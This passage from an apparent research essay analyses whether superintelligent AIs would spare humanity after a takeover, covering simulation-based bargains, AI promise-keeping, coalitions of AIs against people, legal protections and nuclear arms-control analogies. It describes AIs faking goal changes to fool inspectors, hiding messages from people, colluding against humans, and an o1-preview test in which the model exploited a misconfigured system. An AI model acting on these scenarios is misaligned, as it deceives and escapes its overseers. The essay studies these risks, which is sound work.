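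A stronger newcomer might not care that A destroyed B, because it could conclude that A did so only because B was helpless and would treat an equal differently. The newcomers most likely to care are those that expect to be weaker than A at some point, and A needs their goodwill less. A would also control nearly all the evidence of what happened. An AI that had governed the solar system for a million years before meeting anyone could probably invent a history in which people died out on their own.

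Reputation might still be enough to save people because A would give up so little by sparing them. If A assigned a one-in-a-million chance to meeting a power that would reward its restraint with a thousandth of the prize, the expected reward would be 10^−9 of the prize, about twice what A would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. But A can imagine equally improbable powers that would reward something else, such as fast expansion, so it needs some reason to think that rewards for mercy are more likely.

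### Could the system be in a simulation?

Matolcsi (2024) offers such a reason in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Rolf Nelson raised the idea on the SL4 mailing list in 2007. In Matolcsi's version, people in some worlds build a superintelligence that shares their goals, and they go on to settle a large part of the universe. They use a small fraction of their resources to simulate civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.

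When a simulated AI takes over, its makers watch what it does. They reward it with ten real planets if it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves people free on Earth, and changes its own code so that it will never harm them. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real. If it first harms people or starts testing whether its surroundings are real, it can expect at most a server to run on.

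An AI in the real world could not tell that it was in the real world. Let σ be the probability it gives to being in one of these simulations. By sparing Earth, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is not. If it values every planet equally, it should spare Earth when

10σ > 1 − σ,

which means when σ is above 1/11, or about 9%.

The simulators can raise σ by running more simulations. Suppose that out of every 100 civilisations like ours, one keeps control of its AI and runs ten simulations, while the other 99 lose control. There are then 10 simulated takeovers for every 99 real ones, so σ is about 9.2%, which is just enough. If fewer civilisations kept control, the simulators could compensate with more simulations or larger rewards.

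The AI researcher Nate Soares had already criticised several simpler proposals of this kind. He argued that people cannot fool a superintelligence with simulations built on today's computers, or get half the universe in exchange for a reward worth less than that. Matolcsi agrees, and asks for only one planet. Soares has also raised three objections that are relevant to the stronger version.

One objection is that success may be far rarer than people's forecasts suggest. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance only because they don't know which outcome is already settled, in which case almost all nearby worlds turn out the same way. Soares estimates that if success would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses, the survivors would have too few resources to buy the losers a single star. Matolcsi answers that the simulators could belong to any roughly similar civilisation, including one whose history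 diverged from ours 200 years ago.

Soares also doubts that the survivors could guess what an unknown AI would want in return. This is a problem for bargains between separate worlds, but simulators would give planets to the AI they were simulating, which could choose how to use them. Finally, he doubts that the simulators would give up planets at all. Giving away ten planets to save one is a bad trade for anyone who wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy lives. Matolcsi expects that at least some people, including himself, would do it anyway because they do not want their friends and children to die.

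The AI could lose much more than a planet by sparing people. If the fastest way to launch probes is to turn Earth into a factory, sparing people would delay the launch. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. Competition from expanding aliens might raise the loss to one part in 100 million. Matolcsi thinks supporters could offer ten times that. The AI could also avoid most of the delay by building its factories on Mars, or lose little if it needed the time to plan anyway.

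The weakest part of the argument is σ, because nobody can count the civilisations that would run these simulations, or those that would simulate Earth for unrelated reasons and reward other behaviour. Matolcsi considers a successful humanity one of the most likely simulators, but concedes that an AI might find too many candidates to draw any conclusion, or might refuse to give up a planet it can see in exchange for ten that it cannot. The argument gives an AI some reason to hesitate, but how much depends on how the AI handles questions that people have not settled either.

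### A small concern for others

A system that cared even slightly about people would spare them without being threatened or offered anything in return. Suppose it valued their survival at a millionth of everything else it could achieve with the Sun's output. Leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up only about 1/2,200 of the value it placed on their survival, so it would readily do so. That much concern for people seems a modest thing to hope for in a system that has learned from human writing.

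Yudkowsky replies that the small share of resources needed to spare Earth gives little reason to expect an AI to do so. Earth's share of the Sun's output corresponds to $77.18 of a $170 billion fortune, and Arnault does not send a stranger $77.18 merely because he can afford it. He would also have to want to, and the argument needs to explain why an AI would. If he gave $77 to causes at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that. An AI is much more likely to care slightly about something than to care slightly about people in particular.

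That is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system. It is weaker against someone who thinks training on human writing makes an AI more likely to care about people than about a random object. That disagreement is about what training produces, and Yudkowsky leaves that argument to other work.

It would also help if the AI wanted only a few gigawatts, since it could then leave the rest. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at such a system, because a more driven one would earn them more. He cites a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The computer the model was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a misconfigured control system, used it to start a new copy of the target, and had the copy print the answer. This is evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence that a system would want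 unlimited energy, since the model stopped once it had the answer.

An AI that cares a little about humans may also protect the wrong thing. Matolcsi worries that an AI trained on human data could have strong preferences about what happens to people, and that people might hate the result. An AI that valued human minds but not human freedom might keep everyone in a digital copy of Earth that takes few resources to run.

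A slight concern would also count for little during a takeover. If a more violent plan raised A's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, A would reject it only if it valued the lives at stake at more than a thousandth of the prize, which is a thousand times the concern in the example above. Matolcsi's rewards have the same limitation. He quotes Paul Christiano's estimate that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

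### Promises made before dominance

The weaker side might hope to secure its share earlier, while the future winner still needs its cooperation. Suppose A promised B 30% of the prize when the two were close in strength. A now has p = 0.99 and cA = 0.01, so B could get at most 2% by threatening to fight. A would give up at least 28% of the prize by keeping its promise, and Bengio and colleagues expect an AI in that position to break it.

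Some people have hoped that a sufficiently rational AI would keep its word anyway. As with programs that read each other's code, an agent can benefit from being one that keeps promises if others can recognise such agents and will deal only with them. Soares agrees that such agents exist in theory, but argues that they cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. Whether cooperating does so depends on how well people can tell honest AIs from dishonest ones.

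Suppose people have an AI locked up and will release it in return for a share s of the universe. Let a be the chance that they release an AI that will pay, and b the chance that they release one that will not. An AI that pays can expect a(1 − s), and one that cheats can expect b. Paying is better only if

s < 1 − b/a.

If people release 90% of honest AIs and 81% of dishonest ones, they can ask for no more than a tenth. If they cannot tell the two apart, they release both at the same rate and can ask for nothing. Competition could have the same effect, because a company that releases its AI because a rival is close behind would have done so whether or not the AI meant to pay.

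The formula also suggests a reply to Soares, which is that people would need to be only very slightly better than chance at spotting a cheat to secure a billionth of the universe. Soares answers that their average success is irrelevant. A superintelligence could work out, almost with certainty, whether the people who released it would have noticed a difference if this particular system had been planning to cheat. If they would not have, it loses nothing by cheating. He adds that people who understood an AI well enough to verify its promise could probably build one that wanted to help them without any bargain.

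The best reply to Bengio and colleagues is that an AI might change its goals before it becomes dominant, whereas the prediction that deals end at takeover assumes that its goals stay the same. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips, and people fear it enough to switch it off with a probability of 0.6. It can then expect 0.4 of the prize. If it rewrites its goals so that it also wants people to have a tenth of everything, and they can see that it has done so, the probability of a shutdown might fall to 0.1. It would then have a 0.9 chance of getting 0.9 of the prize for paperclips, an expected share of 0.81, which is about twice as much as before. Once dominant, it will not want to break the deal, because keeping it has become one of its goals.

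This reply still requires inspection. If the AI could fake the change, it would expect 0.9 instead of 0.81, so people must be able to catch more than a tenth of fakes, the same condition as before. But inspectors would be looking for a goal the system already has, which should be easier than predicting whether a far more capable successor will keep an old promise.

The AI would also have to make sure its new goal lasted. Matolcsi points out that it would need to solve much of the alignment problem for itself before it could be sure that its later versions would keep that goal. A mistake might not show until nobody could correct it. Going first is also risky for the AI, because people may be unable to promise credibly that they won't switch it off later, a doubt Salib and Goldstein raise. Both sides would need time to settle these questions while people could still refuse. If the AI went from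 needing people's consent to not needing it in a few weeks, the inspection methods would have to be ready beforehand.

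## Whether a settlement among strong AIs protects weaker parties

Two AIs that avoid war with each other can still take everything from everyone else. Whether strong AIs would compromise with each other is therefore a separate question from whether people or weaker AIs would share in the result, though writers often conflate them. Two AIs that can hurt each other have a reason to spare each other, but that reason doesn't extend to a party that can't hurt them. If the AIs act together against people, people can expect only what a single dominant system would concede.

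### How a weak party can decide the outcome

Suppose AIs A and B each have a strength of 5, people have a strength of 1, and any coalition with more than half of the total strength can seize the whole prize. No party can win alone, but any two can win together. Even one AI and people have enough, with 6 of the total 11.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, measures a party's contribution as the amount it adds by joining a coalition, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. Three parties can join in six orders, and here the second to join always turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party joins second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/3, and people count for as much as an AI five times as strong.

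This result is fragile, as the table shows.

| Strengths of the AIs | Strength of people | People's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 7 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10, after two AIs of strength 5 merge | 1 | 0 |
| Twenty AIs with 5 each | 1 | 1/21 |
| Twenty-one AIs with 5 each | 1 | 0 |

An AI with a strength of 7 takes everything because it can beat the other two parties together. A merger has the same effect, even though nobody has yet taken anything from people. If twenty equal AIs split ten against ten, people can decide the outcome, but twenty-one cannot split evenly. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle 1998) cites game-theoretic work on contests among several states, which likewise found that all of them should survive only under certain distributions of resources.

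When there are two AIs, people have influence only if their strength is greater than the stronger AI's lead over the weaker one. This condition is met if the AIs have strengths of 5 and 4.5 and people have a strength of 1. If both AIs then grow tenfold, to 50 and 45, while people stay at 1, the stronger AI can beat the weaker AI and people combined. People would then lose their influence, even though the ratio between the AIs had not changed.

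### What happens after the victory

The example assumes that a bare majority is enough to win, but a real war at odds of 6 to 5 would be nearly an even gamble. If victory required two-thirds of the total strength, only A and B together could win and people's value would be zero. The Shapley value also treats every order of joining as equally likely, although two AIs might find it easier to deal with each other than with people.

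A more serious omission is what the winners do next. Niou and Ordeshook, in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, model states that compete for a resource that also measures their ability to overcome adversaries. If the same is true here, dividing the prize also divides power. If people help A defeat B and collect a third of the 11 units, they hold about 3.7 units against A's 7.3, and A can take them all. To match A, people would need 4.5 of the 5 units captured from B, but A would be unlikely to fight a war that left it with another equal rival.

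People do better if neither AI wins. While A and B remain rivals, each has a reason to stop the other from taking people's resources, and people can support whichever is losing. But A and B can also settle their rivalry by dividing people's resources between them. If A seized people's unit alone, it would lead B by 6 to 5, so B would resist. If they split it equally, each would have 5.5. Both would gain and neither would pull ahead, so the balance of power would give neither a reason to object.

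### Laws that cover everyone

If strong AIs need laws for their own purposes, those laws might protect people even if people are weak. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares life among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want neighbours who respect their property, and they needn't care much whether those neighbours share their values. If robots keep the peace with people using the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects people's savings to buy them a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world.

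Hanson's follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, explains why the strong might keep such a law. Working people could agree to rob today's retirees, but the robbery would be hard to organise, and success would make it easier to rob another group next, which might include some of the robbers. In a simple example, 100 AIs own one unit each, and people own one unit between them. If the AIs seize that unit and share it equally, each gains 0.01 units. An AI should refuse if the precedent raises its own chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point.

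*Might law save us from uncaring AI* treats law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever comes under attack. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit a new majority before the old one finds out. If each of 100 equal AIs would report a plot with a probability of 5%, a plotter that needs 50 recruits has only about an 8% chance of recruiting them unreported. Among three equal AIs, a plotter needs one recruit and has a 95% chance. The protection therefore depends heavily on the number of strong parties, and two AIs that control nearly everything need not fear a hostile majority.

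The law also protects victims less when a clear line separates them from everyone else. If AIs robbed only biological creatures, the precedent would not threaten any AI. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore favours a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations, with trade and friendship among them, and warns against separate legal systems for people and machines. Hanson also wants robots integrated into society, because violence is more common between groups that live apart.

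It is hard to tell how much of today's peace is due to law, since most people would not want to rob their grandparents even if they could get away with it. The treatment of criminals and hated minorities is a better test of law's effect. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* tentatively concludes that societies often treat such groups terribly, but usually much better than they would without law. This conclusion is based on impression rather than systematic study.

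Even secure property might not be enough to live on. If people kept 0.1% of an economy that grew a millionfold, they would own a thousand times as much as the whole world produces today. But if the price of land rose as fast as the economy, they could afford only about 0.1% of the land. A commenter on Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights worries that AIs would outcompete people in every way, including the cost of staying alive, though he says expansion into space might make room for both.

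### If AIs no longer need laws

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies to Hanson that merged AIs would not need laws among themselves. If AIs are likely to be able to merge, he thinks, efforts to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era will probably be futile. He also objects that a comfortable retirement for humans would still leave most of the universe's potential value unrealised. That objection matters more to someone who wants human values to shape the distant future than to someone who mainly wants people to survive.

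The reply is convincing if the strong AIs merge. Even if they don't, better coordination weakens the protection that Hanson describes. In the example with 100 AIs, suppose the AIs can examine one another and approach only reliable partners, so the probability that a potential recruit reports the plot falls from 5% to 0.1%. The plotter's chance of success then rises from 8% to 95%.

AIs that still needed laws could also write new ones that covered only themselves. Hanson's best answer is that rewriting the law is risky for anyone who might lose from the next revision. This works for a large and varied population of AIs that developed under existing law and has no obvious way to decide whom to exclude, but it doesn't work well for a few similar systems that became superhuman within months of one another.

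### One friendly AI in ten

People could also benefit from a settlement because some of the strong AIs want them to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is only a 10% chance that it shares those values, but if a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will. They tentatively conclude that people are safer with many superintelligences than with one.

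With 20 independent AIs, the chance that at least one is friendly is

1 − 0.9^20,

or about 88%. The chance that a majority are friendly is less than one in a million. The argument therefore depends on how much a friendly minority can achieve. If the AIs divide resources in proportion to their strength, two friendly AIs out of 20 would control a tenth of everything, which would be far more than people need to live on. If a majority can simply take what it wants, the two friendly AIs may be unable to protect even themselves.

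Friendly AIs might also be weaker than the others, since good values rule out some useful actions. If the two friendly AIs were each half as strong as each of the others, they would hold about 5% of the total strength instead of 10%.

AIs trained by the same method may also fail in the same way. If all 20 are trained by a method that has a 10% chance of working for all of them and otherwise fails for all of them, the chance of getting at least one friendly AI is 10%, the same as with a single system. If the AIs are equally likely to share one outcome or to have independent outcomes, the chance is about 49%. More varied training would make a shared failure less likely, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that it could also make it harder to align all the AIs using one strategy.

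War among the AIs is a further danger, because people could become what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "civilian casualty". Say people have a 60% chance of surviving among many AIs at peace and no chance if those AIs fight a long war. They would be better off than with a single AI that has a 10% chance of being friendly, as long as the probability of such a war was below about 83%. If the chance of surviving the peace were only 15%, the probability of war would have to be below about 33%.

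### Who gets to make the last offer?

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues against some people's hope of staying safe among unfriendly AIs by playing them off against each other. His main reason is that the AIs would communicate much better with each other than with people.

He imagines a tribe that offers to help one of two rival colonial powers in exchange for protection. The offer is attractive, but the two powers meet far more often with each other than with the tribe. One of them hints at the offer to win a concession in another dispute. The other learns what the tribe is planning and makes a better offer. The tribe isn't there to respond, and the powers agree to exploit it together, even though they hate each other more than they hate the tribe.

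The example with strengths of 5, 5 and 1 shows why speed would matter so much. If A and B agree to split a prize of 100 equally, people can offer A 60 and keep 40. B would then get nothing, so it can offer A 70 and keep 30. This can continue indefinitely, because any division leaves some pair with at most 67 between them, and that pair could take all 100 by excluding the third party. A party that can keep making offers until the moment of action therefore has a large advantage over one that has to wait for its next meeting.

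Ruthenis thinks superintelligences would probably have other ways to cooperate. They might reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would do, or they might hide messages from people in ordinary text. They could also build a common successor. They would have no reason to teach people how to join the deal, since another party would leave each of them with a smaller share.

One commenter objected that colonial powers competed fiercely and cooperated very little, and that a tribe's choice of ally mattered. The Cherokee, for instance, fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. But the Cherokee's later history supports a more limited version of Ruthenis's argument. In the 1830s, once the United States no longer faced serious European competition in the region, it forced most of them off their land, and thousands died.

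Another commenter suggested that engineers could run an AI as a service that handles each request separately and then forgets it, which would leave it little chance to negotiate with other AIs. This is a good precaution, but it stops helping once the AIs run their own computers. A third objection is that partly friendly AIs would form a coalition around their shared concern for people, while the hostile ones would have less in common. That is plausible, but like the one-in-ten argument, it relies on some AIs being friendly.

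### Agreements people cannot check

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that people cannot take part in agreements between superintelligences, partly because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He would expect 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

In his example, people use an AI that secretly wants paperclips to check the designs of an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approved its designs. The checker would need to verify the commitment, which a superintelligence might be able to do but a person could not. More simply, the designer could hide in its design the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker would see this and approve the design.

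Deals that depend on reading code put people at a disadvantage, because people cannot check what the AIs will do and have no code to show them. FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, would defect against a person simply because the person has no code to use in the proof. This is a strong objection to any plan in which people negotiate directly with superintelligences. It is weaker at an earlier stage, when AIs may be no better than people at reading AI networks.

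But people can benefit from an agreement without signing it. Parents can make a contract for a child, and an AI that cared about people could insist on their protection as part of its own share. In the AI Futures scenario, people benefit from the three-way division of space because one of the three AIs acts for them. People would have to be right about that AI's goals, and if they could reliably build AIs that cared about them, they would have less need to rely on rivalry. Still, they would need only one trustworthy AI strong enough to bargain, even if the others were as hostile as Ruthenis expects.

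### Africa and Poland

In the late nineteenth century, European powers divided most of Africa without going to war with one another over it. They agreed on rules for claiming territory at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, in which no African ruler took part. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, but France withdrew and the two governments settled the boundary the next year. The European powers' treaties and laws among themselves did little to protect Africans.

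This is evidence against Hanson's hope that the strong will extend their own law to the weak. It is not decisive, because Europeans and Africans mostly lived apart under separate legal systems, the condition in which he expects violence. Poland is a harder case for him. It was a recognised European state with treaties of its own, yet Russia and Prussia divided it in 1772, 1793 and 1795, joined by Austria in the first and last partitions. Frederick the Great of Prussia promoted the 1772 partition partly to prevent a war between Austria and Russia, whose victories over the Ottoman Empire had alarmed the Austrians. Each of the three powers received Polish land, which limited how far any of them could get ahead of the others. A and B do the same when they split people's single unit.

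Poland also tried to use one strong neighbour against another by signing a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790. When Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia refused to help, and the following year it joined Russia in taking more Polish territory.

These cases show that balanced powers can settle at a weaker party's expense. They don't show how often this happens, because writers pick them for the weaker party's loss. Ethiopia, by contrast, defeated an Italian army in 1896 and kept its independence for another 40 years. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory to Britain and France but survived between their colonies, partly because both preferred a buffer to a shared border. In 1839, five great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, which lasted until Germany invaded in 1914.

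Conquest also had limits that might not apply to AIs. Colonial governments and the rulers of partitioned Poland wanted workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they had reason to keep most of their new subjects alive. An AI with enough robots would not need people for any of these purposes.

A strong AI could find a buffer useful. Two AIs might leave important chip factories in human hands if neither could tolerate the other owning them. People would then be safe for the same reason neutral Belgium was in the nineteenth century, but only until the AIs found a way to divide the factories and check that both kept to the division.

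## What the record of states shows about parity and dominance

The great powers that guaranteed Belgium's neutrality were roughly balanced, and none was strong enough to rule the others. Belgium had a long peace under this balance, but the guarantors eventually fought one another in the First World War. Political scientists still disagree about whether peace or war is the more typical outcome of a rough balance of power.

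### Two theories of peace

Balance-of-power theorists think peace is most secure when rivals are about equally strong, because none can expect an easy victory. Kenneth Waltz, one of the best known, argued that states will try to balance any state that becomes too strong, because they have to worry about what it could do, whatever its current intentions. He considered a world with two great powers the most stable kind, because each watches the other closely and responds quickly to its gains. Balancing can involve war, as it did when coalitions fought Napoleon to restore a balance.

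A. F. K. Organski argued that war is more likely between near equals, because a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting and a much weaker one would be foolish to resist. William Wohlforth made a similar argument about the United States after the Cold War, when no other state was strong enough to challenge it. But Nuno Monteiro points out that the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years of that period. Its opponents, such as Iraq and Serbia, were far weaker. American dominance may have prevented wars between great powers, but it didn't stop the United States from attacking weaker states.

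Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, explains why it is hard to choose between the two theories by argument alone. As A grows stronger, B becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, but A also demands more. Organski's argument relies on B's willingness to give in, while the balance-of-power argument relies on an equal opponent restraining A's demands.

### What the statistics show

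*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) examined the outbreak of war across all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. When each factor was considered alone, the data generally supported the claim that states of roughly equal power fight more often. When the factors were considered together, the lack of an overwhelming advantage on one side ranked fifth of six dangerous conditions. A common border ranked first, followed by the absence of an alliance, of an advanced economy and of democracy. The ranking does not show how much parity raises the risk, but it suggests that knowing whether two states share a border is more useful for predicting war than comparing their armies. AIs connected to the internet could all reach one another, so in that respect all rivals would be neighbours.

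Powell lists several other studies, which disagree even about the direction of the effect. Siverson and Tennefoss, who studied international conflicts from 1815 to 1965, found equal power safer. Moul found it more dangerous in serious disputes between European great powers from 1815 to 1939. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey studied wars involving major powers from 1820 to 1965 and found equality safer in the nineteenth century but more dangerous in the twentieth. Maoz found no significant relationship in disputes from 1815 to 1976. Mansfield found that war was least likely at both extremes, when power was even and when one side was dominant.

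Statistics on war also count a state that gives in as being at peace. Czechoslovakia surrendered its border regions to Germany in 1938 without fighting, and Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March almost unopposed. A finding that dominance reduces war would therefore not mean that the weaker side is safe.

In *War and Peace*, Levy (2017) describes the period since 1945 as the longest without a great-power war in 500 years. This period does not clearly favour either theory, because it includes decades of near parity between the United States and the Soviet Union and decades of American dominance. Levy adds that wars became more severe as great-power wars became rarer. Nuclear weapons continued that trend by making a great-power war potentially ruinous for both sides. In Fearon's model, this leaves more room for a deal, whichever side is stronger.

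### The gap between power and possessions

Powell thinks the statistical studies may conflict partly because most of them did not control for what each state already had. A weak state with a lot of territory is a more tempting target than an equally weak state with little, because its neighbours have more to take.

In his model, A holds a share q of the prize and would win a war for all of it with probability p. Both sides know p, but neither knows how much the other would lose by fighting. In his main example, that loss is equally likely to be anything from zero to the value of the whole prize. The two sides can exchange offers, and either can attack. The probability of war depends on the gap between A's power and its possessions, g = |p − q|. It is

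g − g²

when g is at most 1/2, and stays at 1/4 when g is larger.

Suppose A and B each hold half of the prize, but A's chance of winning a war is 0.9. B has to decide how much to concede without knowing how much A would lose by fighting. If B would lose 0.4 by fighting, it does best to offer A 0.6 of the prize. A accepts if it would lose more than 0.3 by fighting, so the risk that it attacks is 30%. If B would lose only 0.1, it does best to concede nothing, and the risk is 40%. Averaged over all the losses B might expect, the probability of war is 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.24.

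| A's chance of winning | Probability of war if A holds 0.5 | Probability of war if A holds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0 |

Equal power is safe here if the two sides hold equal shares of the prize. If A holds nine-tenths of it, equal power is dangerous because B can hope to gain more by fighting. Dominance by A is safe in that case because it removes B's hope of gaining.

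The maximum of 1/4 depends on the range of losses that Powell chose, but for any two states that are not risk-seeking, war is least likely when the division of power matches the division of possessions. Fearon had found that the distribution of power did not affect the probability of war. In his model, one state imposes a new division and the other must accept it or fight, so their earlier possessions do not affect that choice.

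Powell leaves out third parties and changes in power, and assumes that gaining territory does not make a state stronger. All three could matter for AIs. But his result reveals a danger that comparing strength alone would miss. An AI that was as powerful as its rival but owned nothing would have a gap of 0.5, at which war is most likely in the example. Letting AIs hold property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, could narrow the gap, but it would widen again if an AI's power grew faster than the parties could revise their agreement.

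### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. An article in the magazine Dialogue Review, which draws on Bostrom's work, describes two ways the United States might have used this monopoly to create a singleton. It could have threatened the Soviet Union with a nuclear attack, and carried out the threat if necessary to destroy the Soviet bomb programme. Or it could have established a world government with itself at the centre. The mathematician John von Neumann was a prominent advocate of preventive nuclear war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported it at times.

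The American nuclear advantage was less decisive than it sounds. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and bombers would have had to fly them deep into Soviet territory. The Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe.

In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international agency to control nuclear energy. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after a system of inspection and control was working. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. It also expected America's allies to outvote it once it lost its veto, and it rejected the plan.

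The agency proposed in the Baruch Plan would have enforced the rules on both sides, but the Soviet Union, as the weaker side, expected the United States to control it. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its own programme, while American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after the United States gave up its arsenal. The Soviet Union could also improve its position by waiting. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, although the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

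The United States was thus a declining power with a reason to attack early. As a rough rule, such a power gains from war only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than its losses from the war, measured as a share of what is at stake. If the Soviet bomb was going to lower America's chance from 0.8 to 0.5, an attack made sense only if American losses would be less than 0.3 of what was at stake. After 1945, even a victorious war could easily have brought greater losses than that.

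Dialogue Review offers several other reasons for American restraint. Killing the inhabitants of 20 Soviet cities would have been a moral catastrophe, the public might not have supported it, and the financial cost would have been enormous. The article also mentions states' dislike of gambling and the risk of internal splits, two of the inhibitions that Bostrom thinks an AI might lack.

Practical weakness is the reason most likely to apply to an AI, since a lead in research does not by itself provide weapons. An AI could also overestimate how long its lead would last, as the CIA did, but an AI that knew its lead was short would have more reason to hurry.

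Public opposition would restrain an AI only while it needed people's help, and moral objections would restrain it only if it cared at all about its victims. The article imagines a state that could disarm every other country by flipping a switch, without killing anyone or damaging anything. If an AI had such a weapon, most of the reasons for restraint in the 1940s would no longer apply.

### Arms control under near parity

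By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States. In May 1972 the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union kept more land-based missiles, about 1,600 against 1,054, while the United States had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed the same day, allowed each country to defend only two sites against missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The two countries later reduced the limit to one site each.

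Neither side had much to gain by cheating. Satellites could count missile silos, and both countries promised not to interfere with the satellites. Even 100 hidden missiles would not have made a first strike safe, since missile submarines would have survived to retaliate. The limits on missile defence protected this ability. In the earlier model of cheating, these conditions correspond to quick detection and a very small chance that one breach wins outright.

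The parties also kept cooperating after some breaches. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the missile-defence treaty, and the United States complained for years without withdrawing. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Under the grim strategy, in which a single breach ends cooperation permanently, the treaty would have collapsed.

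The missile freeze did less to stop the arms race. It limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides spent the 1970s putting more warheads on each missile. AIs that agreed to limit how many chips they had would similarly have a reason to find ways to get more out of each chip.

Arms-control agreements later ended for several reasons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea, and Russia was too weak to impose much of a penalty for building them. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in June 2002. The next day, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2019 the United States withdrew from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden type.

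New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 18 inspections of the other's facilities a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. Both countries then had to rely mostly on their own intelligence.

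New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two sides negotiated, but President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). By December, negotiations on a replacement had not begun.

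Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps to limit arsenals. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to talk about starting a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

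ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) explains that the United States and Russia still carry out measures they negotiated during the Cold War to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that they have an agreement to notify each other of certain missile launches. Each side wants the other to recognize its missile tests as tests, so neither gains much by breaking such an agreement.

China's growing arsenal makes a new treaty harder. According to Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* (2026), China has about 600 warheads, compared with stockpiles of 3,700 in the United States and 4,400 in Russia. A freeze would make this inequality permanent. China also relies on secrecy to ensure that its smaller force would survive an attack, and an enemy could learn from inspections where to aim. B faces the same difficulty when it can prove its strength only by revealing a secret that A could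 use against it. ECFR suggests that China might accept a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but this limit would restrain China very little because it is unlikely to exceed that number anyway.

### How AIs differ from states

The Soviet Union obtained detailed plans of the American bomb from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, but it still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium. An AI that stole a rival's weights could run an equally capable system as soon as it had enough chips. Theft could therefore restore parity much faster among AIs than it did among states. Copies would also be easier to hide than missile silos, which would help a weaker AI survive an attack but make it harder to verify limits on its strength.

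States seldom merge with their rivals, and when they do, their old populations remain. England and Scotland formed a single kingdom in 1707, and Scots still debate whether to leave the union. If two AIs merged completely, neither would remain to reconsider. The record of states is therefore weak evidence of how often AIs would choose a merger over a balance of power.

American officials could not inspect Stalin's mind to learn whether he would keep a promise. They could only watch what his government built and did. AIs that learned to examine each other's goals could trust agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union could not. Until then, they would find it harder to check on each other than the two governments did, because more of what matters would be inside computers, where satellites cannot see it.

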